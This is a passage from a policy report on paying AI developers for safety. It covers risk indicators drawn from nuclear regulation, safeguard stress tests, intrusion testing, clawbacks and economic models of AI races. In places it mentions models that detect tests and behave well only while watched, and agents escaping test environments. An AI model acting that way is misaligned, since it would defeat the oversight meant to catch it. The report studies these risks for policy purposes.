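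A government could make the same mistake with AI by paying for a low average rate of harmful answers. If a model gives 900 rude answers and one answer that helps someone make a biological weapon, its developer can cut the total by a third by eliminating 300 rude answers, without fixing the dangerous one. The government would need to score dangerous answers separately, or weight them so heavily that no number of trivial improvements could offset one.

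### How nuclear regulators estimate risk

Nuclear regulators can't judge safety by waiting for accidents either. If the goal is no more than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, proving it from a record with no core damage would take 30,000 reactor-years. That is almost three centuries for the 104 reactors licensed in the United States in 2004.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead combines several kinds of evidence. It keeps inspectors at every plant and rates each problem they find by how much it reduces the margin of safety. Operators report indicators such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. Engineers also model sequences of failures that could lead to an accident. For example, if a certain leak happens once in 100 years and the backup cooling fails once in 1,000 attempts, the combination should happen once in 100,000 years. Pumps and valves fail often enough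 for engineers to estimate many of these numbers from experience.

Precursor analysis applies the same kind of model to real mishaps. If a reactor loses its main cooling and the one remaining backup would fail 1% of the time, analysts treat the event as a 1% chance of an accident, even though no accident occurred. Weighting near misses this way is much more informative than simply counting them, as long as the model includes the right failures.

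#### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the pressurised water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

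The NRC consistently rated the operator a "good performer" while the acid was eating through the lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that this rating led to fewer inspections and fewer questions. Inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and clogging the air monitors, but didn't realise what they meant. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that a task force later concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC had failed to use information it already had.

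The modelled risk was also unreliable. In 2001, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to check for cracks by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until its planned shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC estimated the risk and agreed to let the reactor run until mid-February. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's estimate was too low and didn't account for uncertainty, which they thought was large enough to make the estimate's value questionable. Even this low estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted.

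But other parts of the system worked. The NRC asked for the checks because inspectors had found large cracks at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. The industry then ranked all 69 reactors of the same general type by whether they already had cracks and how closely their age and operating temperature matched Oconee's. Davis-Besse was among the 12 of greatest concern. Workers found the hole before anyone was hurt because a problem at one plant had prompted a search at others. AI developers could also check their own systems for problems found elsewhere if they shared enough detail about their incidents.

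Davis-Besse also shows the danger of rewarding a good score with less scrutiny. The plant's high rating led the NRC to collect less of the evidence that could have shown the rating was wrong. If a government pays AI developers for good safety scores, it should inspect the developers with the best scores at least as often as the rest.

### Candidates for AI

For AI, an equivalent model might multiply the number of serious theft attempts each year, the chance that one succeeds, and the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe. With 0.5 attempts a year, a 4% chance of success and a 10% chance of catastrophe, the risk is 0.2% a year. An assessor can test the chance of success, but the other two numbers are little better than guesses. If each of those two could be three times too high or too low, the risk could be from about 0.02% to 1.8% a year.

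However, halving the 4% would halve the risk whatever the other numbers were, as long as attackers didn't respond by trying more often or switching to another route. A government can therefore have good reason to pay for a better safeguard even if it doesn't know the total risk. The indicators below differ mainly in how directly they measure part of such a chain.

#### Near misses

Near misses can have the same causes as disasters. Before the Texas City explosion, the same drum and chimney system had released flammable material eight times, and only two of those releases were investigated as safety incidents. An AI near miss might be an agent that escapes its test environment but does no damage outside it.

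The link between escapes and catastrophes is plausible but hard to quantify for AI, because analysts don't have a tested model of how many further failures separate the two. A low count of escapes is also a poor basis for payment, since developers can report fewer of them. Paying for thorough investigations avoids this problem, and Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) quotes similar advice from the American workplace regulator.

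#### Safeguard stress tests

In a stress test, hired testers try to defeat a safeguard, for instance by tricking a model into explaining how to make a biological weapon. The 3/*n* rule is much more useful here because testers can make 300 attempts in a month. If all 300 fail, the assessor can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time.

The link between safeguards that resist attack and reduced harm is probably the best established, since some safeguard has to fail before a misuser or thief can cause harm. But it holds only for the kinds of attack that testers try. Real attackers can also keep trying, so even a 1% chance of success per attempt can add up to a large risk. The government should therefore pay for resistance to a sustained attack, and test whether the developer notices and blocks someone who keeps trying.

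The link is much weaker for deception, because a model that detects the test may behave well in all 300 attempts and badly in real use.

#### Time to detect intrusions

An assessor could stage break-ins and measure how quickly the developer's staff notice. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the fastest connection a thief could use carries 100 megabits a second, copying them would take about 22 hours. Staff would have to notice the break-in within that time to stop the theft.

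The payment should depend on whether staff notice a test intrusion before a thief could finish copying the model weights. A developer that cuts its average detection time from 30 days to ten could still lose the weights to a thief who needs less than ten days. Test results are a good guide to whether staff would stop a slow theft over a network, but a poor guide for an insider who walks out with a disk. A state might also hide its intrusion better than the testers do.

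#### Graded safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It can cover the whole chain from an attack or a model's misbehaviour to serious harm, including steps that nobody can measure. Independent reviewers could grade each step by whether it rests on a test, expert judgement or an assumption.

In the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. This reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are the project's judgements, so they don't show that safety cases work.

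A safety case is unreliable if its writers overlook or dismiss a real danger. BP's staff had marked overfilling the tower as not credible, and had approved the location of the trailers without a proper hazard analysis. A developer that stood to earn $50 million from its safety case would have even more reason to dismiss a danger. It would help if auditors set their own criteria, as Brundage and colleagues propose, instead of just checking the approach a company has chosen. The government could also pay a second team to look for missing dangers. Even then, a good grade would mean only that qualified people had found no serious flaw in the argument.

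#### Insurance and catastrophe-bond prices

Investors who buy a catastrophe bond lend money and lose it if a specified disaster happens. If the bond pays three percentage points more than a safe loan, investors probably think the yearly chance of losing everything is 3% or less. An insurance premium also reflects the insurer's estimate of the risk. A government could pay developers whose premiums or bond rates fell.

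Bonds are appealing because investors lose their own money if they underestimate the risk. But investors have almost no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and the price they set also includes compensation for uncertainty. They can't lose more than the value of the bond, so the price of a $100 million bond would be nearly the same whether the potential disaster would cause $1 billion or $1 trillion in losses. Insurers also have Oz's problem, because an insurer that charges too little to cover a rare disaster will look successful until the disaster happens.

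A developer could manipulate the price cheaply. Secretly compensating investors for accepting 1% instead of 3% on a $100 million bond would cost $2 million a year and might earn a $50 million reward. The market is also immature. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurance prices may be useful as a second opinion, but their link to actual risk is too uncertain to justify large payments.

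### Whether to pay when the link is unproven

The Illinois insulation trial could check its indicator against gas bills, but AI catastrophes are too rare to check an indicator against. A government that required such a check would never pay for work to prevent rare disasters.

The case for paying based on estimated risk is that an uncertain benefit can still be worth buying. Suppose a payment leads a developer to spend $20 million improving an indicator. Officials think there is a 30% chance that the improvement will prevent $200 million of expected harm and a 70% chance that it will prevent none. The expected benefit is $60 million, three times the cost, even though the work will probably prevent no harm. Refusing to pay also relies on an estimate, namely that the work isn't worth its cost.

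The argument against paying for an indicator is that a bad one can cause harm as well as waste money. At Texas City, executives did not intervene because injury rates were low, and at Davis-Besse a good rating led to fewer inspections. Suppose the AI indicator has a 70% chance of being useless, and that paying for a useless one adds $80 million of expected harm because engineers neglect other safety work and officials relax. The average added harm is then $56 million. With the $20 million of spending, the total cost is $76 million, which exceeds the $60 million benefit.

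The decision therefore depends on what the payment displaces as well as how likely the link is. Staged break-ins and stress tests of safeguards are reasonable to pay for because an assessor can test part of the causal chain directly and the government can keep inspecting everything else. Overall risk estimates, safety-case grades and bond prices are better used to decide where to inspect next. For deception, funding research on better tests would be safer than paying for scores.

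A government could also collect a new indicator for a year or two before basing payments on it. It could then check whether developers with better scores had fewer moderately serious incidents, and whether two assessors gave the same developer similar scores. Once money depends on the indicator, developers will have a reason to change how they produce it, so the data from those first years may be the most trustworthy.

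## Can the money be taken back after a later failure?

A safeguard can pass every test when the government pays for it and turn out to be useless two years later. Recapture, also called clawback, lets a payer demand its money back when that happens. Governments already attach such terms to tax credits and business subsidies, but often don't enforce them.

### Recapture of tax credits

A company that claims the American investment tax credit must repay some or all of it if, within five years, it sells the property that earned the credit or stops using that property for the qualifying purpose. According to PolicyRisk's *§50 Other Special Rules*, the company repays 100% of the credit if this happens in the first year, 80% in the second, and so on down to 20% in the fifth. If the same schedule applied to a $50 million payment for SL3, a developer that abandoned its protections in the third year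 would owe $30 million.

The government can also recapture money to punish conduct. CustomsMobile's *§ 50. Other special rules*, a copy of the statute, lists payments to prohibited foreign entities as another trigger. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* describes a similar rule for companies that take federal money to make computer chips. The government can recover up to the full amount if a company does research with certain foreign organisations or licenses technology to them.

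The credit for low-income housing lasts longer. Investors receive it over ten years but must provide the housing for 15, according to an IRS guide for auditors (2025). A third of each year's credit therefore pays in advance for housing in years 11 to 15, and AJJCS's *Recapture* (2016) describes this third as the part open to recapture. For example, an owner that receives $1.5 million a year for ten years is paid $1 million for each of the 15 years of housing. If the owner breaks the rules after ten years, it has received $15 million for $10 million worth of housing and could lose the extra $5 million. If it breaks them after 13 years, it could lose only $2 million.

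The tax credit for storing carbon dioxide underground may be the closest match to a stolen model, because the gas can leak long after the company has collected the money. Under the draft rules, a company would have subtracted the gas it stored that year from the amount that leaked, then repaid its most recent credits for the remainder. It would have been liable until five years after its last claim, according to Tax Notes' *Consortium Focuses on Recapture Issues in Sequestration Credit Regs*. The oil company Occidental argued in a comment published by Tax Notes that three years was enough, and Global Compliance News reports that the final rules shortened the period. The public bears the risk of any leak after the period ends.

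A developer paid for certified security should stay liable long enough for most thefts to be discovered. The share it repays should depend on when the theft happened, not on when someone discovered it. Otherwise, a developer could repay less by investigating slowly.

### How often governments enforce the terms

American states have long experience with clawbacks because they subsidise companies that promise to create jobs. *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 238 state programs that cost more than $11 billion a year. Of these, 178 had some penalty for companies that broke their promises, but 84 of those 178 let officials waive the penalty or had exceptions in their rules. Another 41 programs paid only after the company had delivered. The remaining 19 had little or no way to respond to a broken promise.

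Mattera and colleagues at the watchdog group Good Jobs First also tried to find out how often states used the penalties. Many agencies had no data or wouldn't share it, and only 14 programs published the names of the companies they had penalised.

Ohio now publishes much more. Ohio Auditor of State's *Report Shows Lack of Compliance Among Companies that Received State Loans* (December 2025) found that almost two thirds of 60 companies had missed their commitments on jobs or payroll. It also found that, among companies whose agreements had closed between 2021 and 2023, the state had taken no action against 39 of the 92 tax-credit recipients that fell short, or against 19 of the 20 borrowers.

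Some of this leniency was reasonable. The auditor counts any shortfall as a failure, so one company failed with 98% of the promised jobs and almost four times the promised payroll. The state excused several others because they had substantially complied. But four companies in the latest group had delivered none of the jobs they promised. When the state did act, it usually lowered the company's future credits instead of asking for money back. The Ohio Auditor of State's *Independent Accountant's Report on Applying Agreed-Upon Procedures* (2025) records one clawback, of about $1.5 million, from the medical device company Inogen. The auditors also checked reports from 14 tax-credit recipients and could match only eight to the evidence. In a Herald-Star story (2025), a spokesman for the state's development department said the department had a strong record of handling taxpayers' money.

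Housing credits may have the opposite problem, which is that nobody knows how many violations there are. Affordable Housing Finance's *GAO Finds Minimal IRS Oversight of LIHTC Program* reports that between 1986 and 2015 the IRS audited only seven of the 56 state agencies that run the program. An IRS official replied in Accounting Today's *IRS Exercises Minimal Oversight of Low-Income Housing Tax Credits* that the IRS had reviewed hundreds of audits and found no widespread violations. But in 2022, a Treasury inspector general found the program's data so unreliable that violations could go undetected, according to AJJCS (2022).

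Even a determined government may recover little. North Carolina's governor demanded "every red cent" back when Dell closed a subsidised factory in 2009. Mattera and colleagues report that Dell repaid about $27.5 million in grants and local subsidies but refused to return an estimated $6 million in tax credits. Massachusetts expected to recover only $3 million of the $21 million in grants it had given Evergreen Solar.

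Officials who have announced a successful program don't want to announce that it failed, and they worry about seeming hostile to business. Both pressures would be stronger with AI, where a government might depend on the same few developers for its own software. AI Now, a research group critical of the industry, wants clawbacks on federal support for data centers to be automatic, proportional to the shortfall, and based on independent data. Automatic clawbacks would help with lapses that officials can prove from computer logs, but would work less well when officials first have to decide whether an incident was the developer's fault.

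### Holding the money first

The government avoids the problem of collecting money if it doesn't hand it all over. It could use any of these tools in place of recapture:

| Tool | Who holds the money | What happens after a failure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recapture | The developer | The government demands repayment | The developer may refuse or be bankrupt |
| Holdback | The government | The government keeps the unpaid part | The developer has to finance the work for longer |
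| Escrow | A neutral party, such as a bank | The bank returns the money under agreed rules | The same, plus fees |
| Bond | A financial company that guarantees repayment | The guarantor pays, then pursues the developer | The developer pays a yearly premium |
| Shared reserve | A fund that all participants pay into | The fund covers the loss | Careful developers pay for others, and the fund can run out |

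Escrow mainly protects the developer from a government that invents reasons not to pay. With a bond, the guarantor risks its own money, so it has a reason to inspect the developer first.

Holding money back is expensive when the developer could earn a higher return on it than the government pays to borrow. Suppose the developer could earn 10% a year and the government borrows at 3%. A promise of $50 million in five years is then worth $31 million to the developer today but costs the government $43 million in today's money. The government bears the extra $12 million only so that it can see whether the safeguard fails before it pays.

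#### California's forest reserve

California's forest carbon program shows how a shared reserve can run short. Companies covered by the state's climate law can offset some of their emissions by buying credits from forest owners who store extra carbon in their trees. The state promises that the carbon will stay there for 100 years. Because forests burn, each project puts between 8.7% and 19.2% of its credits into a reserve called a buffer pool. If a forest loses carbon for reasons outside its owner's control, the state cancels enough credits from the pool to cover the loss.

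Each project's contribution includes 2% to 4% of its credits for wildfire, with a lower rate if the owner manages the forest to reduce fires, and 3% for disease and insects. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* found no published analysis behind these percentages. It estimated that in less than a decade, fires had used up at least 95% of the credits set aside for a century of fires.

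In September 2025, Badgley (2025), in *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem*, estimated that wildfire had consumed almost 40% of the whole pool, twice the share set aside for fire. In July 2026, another fire burned more than half of a project in Oregon. Badgley (2026), in *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*, expected the pool to lose over 500,000 credits as a result, about 2% of what was left. The state can still cover these losses with credits set aside for other risks, but that leaves fewer to cover disease or bankruptcy.

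*Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks* (Wu et al., 2026) uses forest surveys and satellite data to estimate that the pool is too small by a factor of about 6.3 (range 2.2 to 8). That range is wide even though researchers have decades of data on forest fires.

A reserve for AI would start with far less data. Suppose ten developers each receive $50 million and pay 10% of it into a reserve, giving it $50 million. The reserve refunds the government in full whenever a developer suffers a theft despite doing everything required. If each developer has a 1% yearly chance of theft, the reserve would pay out an average of about $25 million over five years. If the true chance is 6.3 times higher, it would need more than $150 million on average. Thefts may also cluster, as forest fires do in a hot summer, because developers share some suppliers and software.

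### How long to wait

Waiting longer to pay gives failures more time to surface but makes the promised money worth less to the developer. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) works out the best compromise when the person being paid makes one hidden choice at the start, such as whether to work carefully.

Let *I*(*t*) measure how much a clean record after *t* years says about that choice. If failures are the only evidence,

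*I*(*t*) = 1 − (chance that a careless developer has no failure by *t*) / (chance that a careful one has none).

This starts at zero and rises towards 1. Hoffmann and colleagues show that if the payment is more than generous enough to attract the developer, the payer should wait until *I* is growing, in percentage terms, only as fast as the cost of waiting. That cost is the gap between the two sides' discount rates, or 7 percentage points a year in the example above. If careless developers fail at a constant rate that is *d* higher than the rate for careful ones, and the gap in discount rates is *g*, the best time to pay is

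*t* = ln(1 + *d*/*g*) / *d*.

In the running example, the SL3 work costs a developer $125 million and saves it $100 million, so the payment has to cover the remaining $25 million. The table uses invented failure rates to compare a payment that depends on no theft occurring with one that depends on surprise inspections finding no serious lapse.

| | No theft | No lapse found |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per year, careful developer | 0.01 | 0.1 |
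| Failures per year, careless developer | 0.03 | 1 |
| Best time to pay | 12.6 years | 2.9 years |
| Value of *I* at that time | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Expected payment needed, in today's value to the developer | $113 million | $27 million |
| The same payment's cost to the government today | $271 million | $33 million |

Waiting for thefts takes over four times as long as waiting for failures that inspectors can find, and costs eight times as much. Even after 12 years, most of the careless developers would have had no theft. A holdback of about three years therefore makes sense for failures that inspectors can find, but a much longer one for rare thefts would be poor value.

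If the developer would otherwise turn the offer down, the best contract may pay on two dates. The early payment makes taking part worthwhile, and the later one rewards care. A government could pay part of the $50 million when the certificate is issued and the rest after three years of inspections.

After the 2008 financial crisis, European rules made banks delay part of key employees' bonuses for at least three years and allowed clawbacks for seven (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*). In the published version of their model, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) conclude that moderate delays can make managers more careful under some conditions, but that very strict ones backfire because forced delay works like a tax on bonuses, and a bank may respond by rewarding managers less for being careful.

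This matters less when a government pays a developer directly, because the government sets the terms itself. But the managers who decide on security today may have left before the holdback is due, so the developer would need to delay some of their pay as well.

### Repayment gives a reason to hide failure

Suppose a developer has received $50 million and then discovers a theft that would oblige it to repay everything. If it discloses the theft, it loses $50 million. If it hides the theft and has a 25% chance of being found out, its expected loss from repayment is only $12.5 million. To make disclosure the cheaper choice, the government needs an additional penalty *F* for hiding it, such that

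0.25 × ($50 million + *F*) > $50 million.

*F* must therefore be more than $150 million, on top of the $50 million repayment. If the chance of discovery were 10%, *F* would have to exceed $450 million. A holdback also tempts a developer to hide a theft, because a developer that reports one loses money it was about to receive.

Triple damages under the False Claims Act come to $150 million in total, which is too little to deter a developer from hiding a theft if the chance of discovery is 25%. But the government can also reduce the repayment for developers that report a theft promptly. If a developer that does so has to repay only $20 million, disclosure costs it less than hiding the theft, which has an expected cost of $37.5 million under the Act. A discount for prompt disclosure may be more practical than a penalty of several hundred million dollars, which courts might reduce and officials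 might hesitate to impose.

People also look for misconduct that the clawback doesn't cover. Many American companies can take back executives' bonuses if they later have to correct their accounts. After adopting such clawbacks, some firms inflated profits less through accounting estimates, which an auditor might reverse, and more through business decisions such as cutting research. Those decisions don't require the firm to correct its accounts later. If a government took back money only after thefts of complete model weights, a developer might similarly move guards and engineers away from protecting training methods and partial copies of the weights.

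Delaying disclosure of a loss can be almost as useful as concealing it. In 2020, a fire burned through Warm Springs, a large forest project in Oregon, which then had 23 months to submit a verified estimate of its losses. Five years after the fire, Badgley could find no public figure, although the regulator and the project's registry had said that the project reported the loss properly. Including the loss would have made the reserve look about 10% smaller. A contract with an AI developer should set deadlines for both reporting an incident and publishing the result of the investigation.

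### Triggers for AI

A recapture rule for AI should depend mostly on things the developer controls:

| Trigger | What the government takes back | Fair if the developer did everything asked? |
|---|---|---|
| False attestation: the developer knowingly gave the assessor or the government false information | The whole payment, plus a penalty | The question doesn't arise, since honesty was one of the things asked |
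| Lapsed safeguard: a certified protection stopped working or no longer covered all the weights | A share for each day of the lapse, after a short period for repairs | Yes, if keeping it running was part of the deal |
| Undisclosed breach: the developer knew of a break-in and missed the reporting deadline | The whole payment, plus a penalty | Yes for the silence, but not for the break-in itself |
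| Serious incident: someone stole the weights or used the model to cause grave harm | Nothing, unless an investigation finds one of the other triggers | No, if the government paid for a certificate |

A developer that makes an honest mistake in an attestation should have to return only the money it wasn't entitled to. A larger penalty would give it a reason not to correct its own errors.

The amount the government can take back should also shrink as the developer delivers what it promised. The law firm Kutak Rock, which advises on such agreements, discusses two cases in which companies stopped performing near the end of their contracts and governments clawed back the entire award. The firm considers this unfair. Taking back everything also gives a company that expects to fall slightly short little reason to keep trying. The five-year schedule for the investment credit avoids this problem.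 For a one-year certificate, the government could use 12 monthly steps instead.

Serious incidents are the hardest case. A developer that met every SL3 requirement and still had its model weights stolen by a foreign state has delivered what the government bought, since SL3 isn't meant to stop states. California's forest program treats owners the same way when lightning burns a well-managed forest.

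The argument for making a blameless developer repay is that no standard lists every sensible precaution. The consortium that commented on the carbon-storage rules objected to excusing companies for leaks caused by volcanoes or terrorists, because companies choose where to build. AI developers similarly choose how many copies of their weights to keep and in which countries. This is a good reason to put some money at risk whatever the cause, but the government should do that through a separate bonus explicitly tied to the outcome, and let the developer keep what it earned for the certificate. A serious incident should always lead to a new inspection.

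### Losses larger than the developer

For rare disasters, even full repayment is a weak deterrent, because reducing an already small risk barely changes what a developer can expect to repay. *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) studies how to motivate a manager who can prevent large, infrequent losses, such as the Texas City explosion, but can't pay for them. In its model, the best contract begins with unpaid probation. If enough time passes without a loss, the company may expand, and if the good record continues, the manager starts to earn a steady wage. A loss puts the manager back on unpaid probation.

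After several losses, the manager has so little future pay left that threatening to withhold it no longer deters carelessness. The contract then shrinks the business, which reduces both the damage that carelessness can do and the manager's gain from it. The equivalent for AI would be to limit how widely a developer can offer its models after repeated incidents. A government that only offers voluntary payments can't do this, because the developer could leave the program. It would need the power to license developers or some other legal power over them.

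The model also assumes that both sides survive each loss and can continue the contract. In 2010, the video-game company 38 Studios promised Rhode Island 450 jobs. It went bankrupt two years later, and The American Prospect reported that the state had to seek repayment alongside the other creditors. An AI developer whose system caused a disaster would face thousands of claims at once, most of them from people with a better case for compensation than the government.

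A holdback or bond would survive the developer's bankruptcy, since someone else holds or guarantees the money. But if a disaster caused $1 trillion in damage, recovering $50 million would cover 0.005% of it. If it killed a large part of the population, there might be no court to order repayment and no government to receive it.

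## Would such payments make competing AI companies safer?

Even if every assessor is accurate and no developer games the tests, payments for safety could achieve less than intended, because developers are racing to build more powerful models and can spend the money on going faster. The evidence on this comes from economic models and one laboratory experiment.

### A basic model of the race

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. If two developers have performance scores of 60 and 40, the first wins 60% of the time. The winner collects a prize unless someone causes a disaster, which can cost every developer money.

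If a developer uses *x* units of computing power for performance and *y* for safety, then

*p* = *B* · *x*ᵝ and *s* = *A* · *y*ᵅ / *p*ᶿ.

Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of research is, and α and β measure how well it scales with computing power. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it gets to make a model safe as its performance improves.

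If a developer doubles both *x* and *y*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, those odds fall by 16% despite the doubled safety research. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α/β. This is a reason to be cautious about rewards such as cheap land and fast permits, which help a developer run data centers for any purpose.

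Helping one developer can also make AI development less safe overall, because rivals may take less care in order to keep up, and the favoured developer's extra care may not make up for it. In the model, a huge subsidy avoids this problem because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. But that result assumes a fixed prize, so the developer gains nothing from better performance once it is sure to win.

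### Subsidies, thresholds and penalties

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen's summary of a follow-up paper with the same co-authors, compares three policies:

- a discount on whatever developers buy for safety research
- a subsidy on all of a developer's spending, if an auditor certifies that it will reach a threshold level of safety
- a penalty for developers that miss the threshold.

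The threshold subsidy, the penalty and the discount all generally promote safety better than a subsidy developers can use as they like. The threshold subsidy and the penalty can be significantly more effective than the discount, both in cost and in how much they increase safety. The summary gives no figures, and Jensen offers the full paper only on request.

A threshold has an advantage over a refund, probably because developers can easily shift money from safety to capability research. If a developer already spends $100 million on safety and the government refunds 40%, it can leave its safety work unchanged and put the $40 million into capability research. With a threshold, the developer gets nothing unless its safety work is good enough.

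This supports paying for certified safety, but in the model, the auditor correctly predicts from each developer's spending plan how safe the developer will be after receiving the subsidy. A real auditor couldn't reliably infer safety from a budget, though an SL3 assessor would at least be inspecting finished protections.

Developers might even welcome penalties. Suppose two developers compete for a $100 billion prize, which a disaster would destroy. If one is careful and the other hasty, the hasty one wins 60% of the time. If both are careful or both are hasty, each has an even chance of winning.

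| | Chance of disaster | Expected gain if careful | Expected gain if hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 2% | $49 billion each | |
| One careful, one hasty | 5% | $38 billion | $57 billion |
| Both hasty | 8% | | $46 billion each |

A developer gains $8 billion by being hasty, whatever its rival does. Both are therefore hasty, and each is $3 billion worse off than if both had been careful. A penalty of more than $8 billion would make both careful, so neither would have to pay it. A reward would also have to exceed $8 billion, and the government would have to pay it to both developers. A $50 million rebate would not change this choice, though it could still pay for protections that don't slow a developer down.

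Rewards work better in an earlier model of technology races, from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020). In several of its scenarios, rewarding developers that follow safety measures speeds up development and keeps their choices safe. Punishment can slow unsafe developers, but it can also reduce innovation through over-regulation.

### Who should receive the money for preventing everyday errors

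Tsoy compares subsidies, audits and fines as ways to reduce errors such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. All three can make the chatbot safer. Fines and strict standards reduce profits, and a very strict standard might drive the AI provider out of the market. Subsidies increase profits but cost public money.

Paying the AI provider may achieve nothing if its customers already do some safety training. Suppose a travel agency wants its chatbot to have 100 units of safety training and the provider supplies 40, so the agency adds 60. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 60, the agency adds only 40, and the chatbot is no safer. In Tsoy's model, requiring a minimum safety level from the provider also makes no difference unless that minimum exceeds the level the agency wants. Subsidising the agency's own training would increase the total amount of safety training.

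Tsoy assumes that audits work perfectly and leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency has little reason to train a model not to help with biological weapons, so paying the provider to do so would probably displace much less work.

The predicted effects of regulation also depend on how a model represents the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which weak minimum standards can reduce safety. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the other model's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

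### Safer methods and a faster race

Gan models catastrophe directly. Three developers divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each puts 50% into capability research and 5% into safety, and together they face a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. Under a shared speed limit set to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

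They race because each developer bears only part of the risk it creates and fears losing the prize. Let *V* be how much one more month of delay would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk. A racing developer accepts the delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*N* is the number of developers (3), and *r* is how much they discount each month of waiting (0.25%). *κ* is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake (0.5). The right-hand side is about 8.3%, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. Under a common limit, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to justify waiting another month.

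A payment for certified safeguards doesn't depend on speed, so it wouldn't remove this incentive to race. Gan reaches the same conclusion about the White House Accord, which provides for audits but doesn't limit speed. But audits or payments could reduce the risk by increasing safety research. The table shows the model's results when every developer puts more of its computing power into safety research.

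| Safety research | Capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Developers race faster when safety research increases or becomes more productive, which offsets part of the benefit. With a 25% improvement in productivity, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up. Across the improvements that Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

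These numbers are all illustrative, and Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes developers race at the assumed speed. If *κ* were half as large, the chance of catastrophe when racing would be 49%. In the bottom row of the table, research uses all the computing power, leaving none for customers. Real developers wouldn't give up all their revenue, so they would probably speed up less than the model predicts.

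The table also gives more reason to favor payments than the comparison with a speed limit suggests, because it shows that more safety research helps most when there is no speed limit. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% reduces the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points when developers are racing, but by less than two points under a common limit.

#### Paying developers to slow down

A government could also pay for delay itself. Gan doesn't calculate a price, but the formulas imply one. The gap between what a racing developer and the whole industry require for another month of delay is 8 percentage points. Each developer bears a third of the hazard it creates, so the government would have to pay it a third of that gap each month, or about 2.7% of its expected stake. For a developer with $500 billion at stake, that is about $13 billion a month.

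The government would also have to pay every developer. If only one developer slowed to the common pace, its rivals would cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%.

#### When faster safety progress helps

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more optimistic about faster safety progress. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, and there is no risk as long as the more advanced one stays at or below a steadily rising safety threshold. If the threshold rises faster, the companies can make more money without taking risks, so they find it easier to keep to a safe pace. But even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

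The two models differ partly because Gan's developers each choose one speed and keep it, so they can't respond if a rival changes speed. Real developers can respond, but only to what they can see. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. An assessor that reported how capable each developer's internal models were might therefore slow a race more than the payment that funded the assessment.

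### The number of competitors

Even unconditional money might make developers safer if there are few of them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few companies, the extra resources can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but above a critical number of companies they increase it.

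Beyond that number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Nobody knows the critical number for the real industry, so it is hard to say whether a developer's use of a cash rebate would reduce or increase the risk.

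The paper considers four other policies, each of which can help in some circumstances: reducing the number of companies, regulating their resources, helping them make binding commitments, and starting a cautious public AI project. A company that convincingly commits to going more slowly and safely can lead its rivals to slow down too. A government could support such a commitment with a contract lasting several years, under which the developer would lose money if it abandoned its safeguards. The sum would have to be large enough to convince rivals that the developer would keep its word.

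### Rebates compared with developers' budgets

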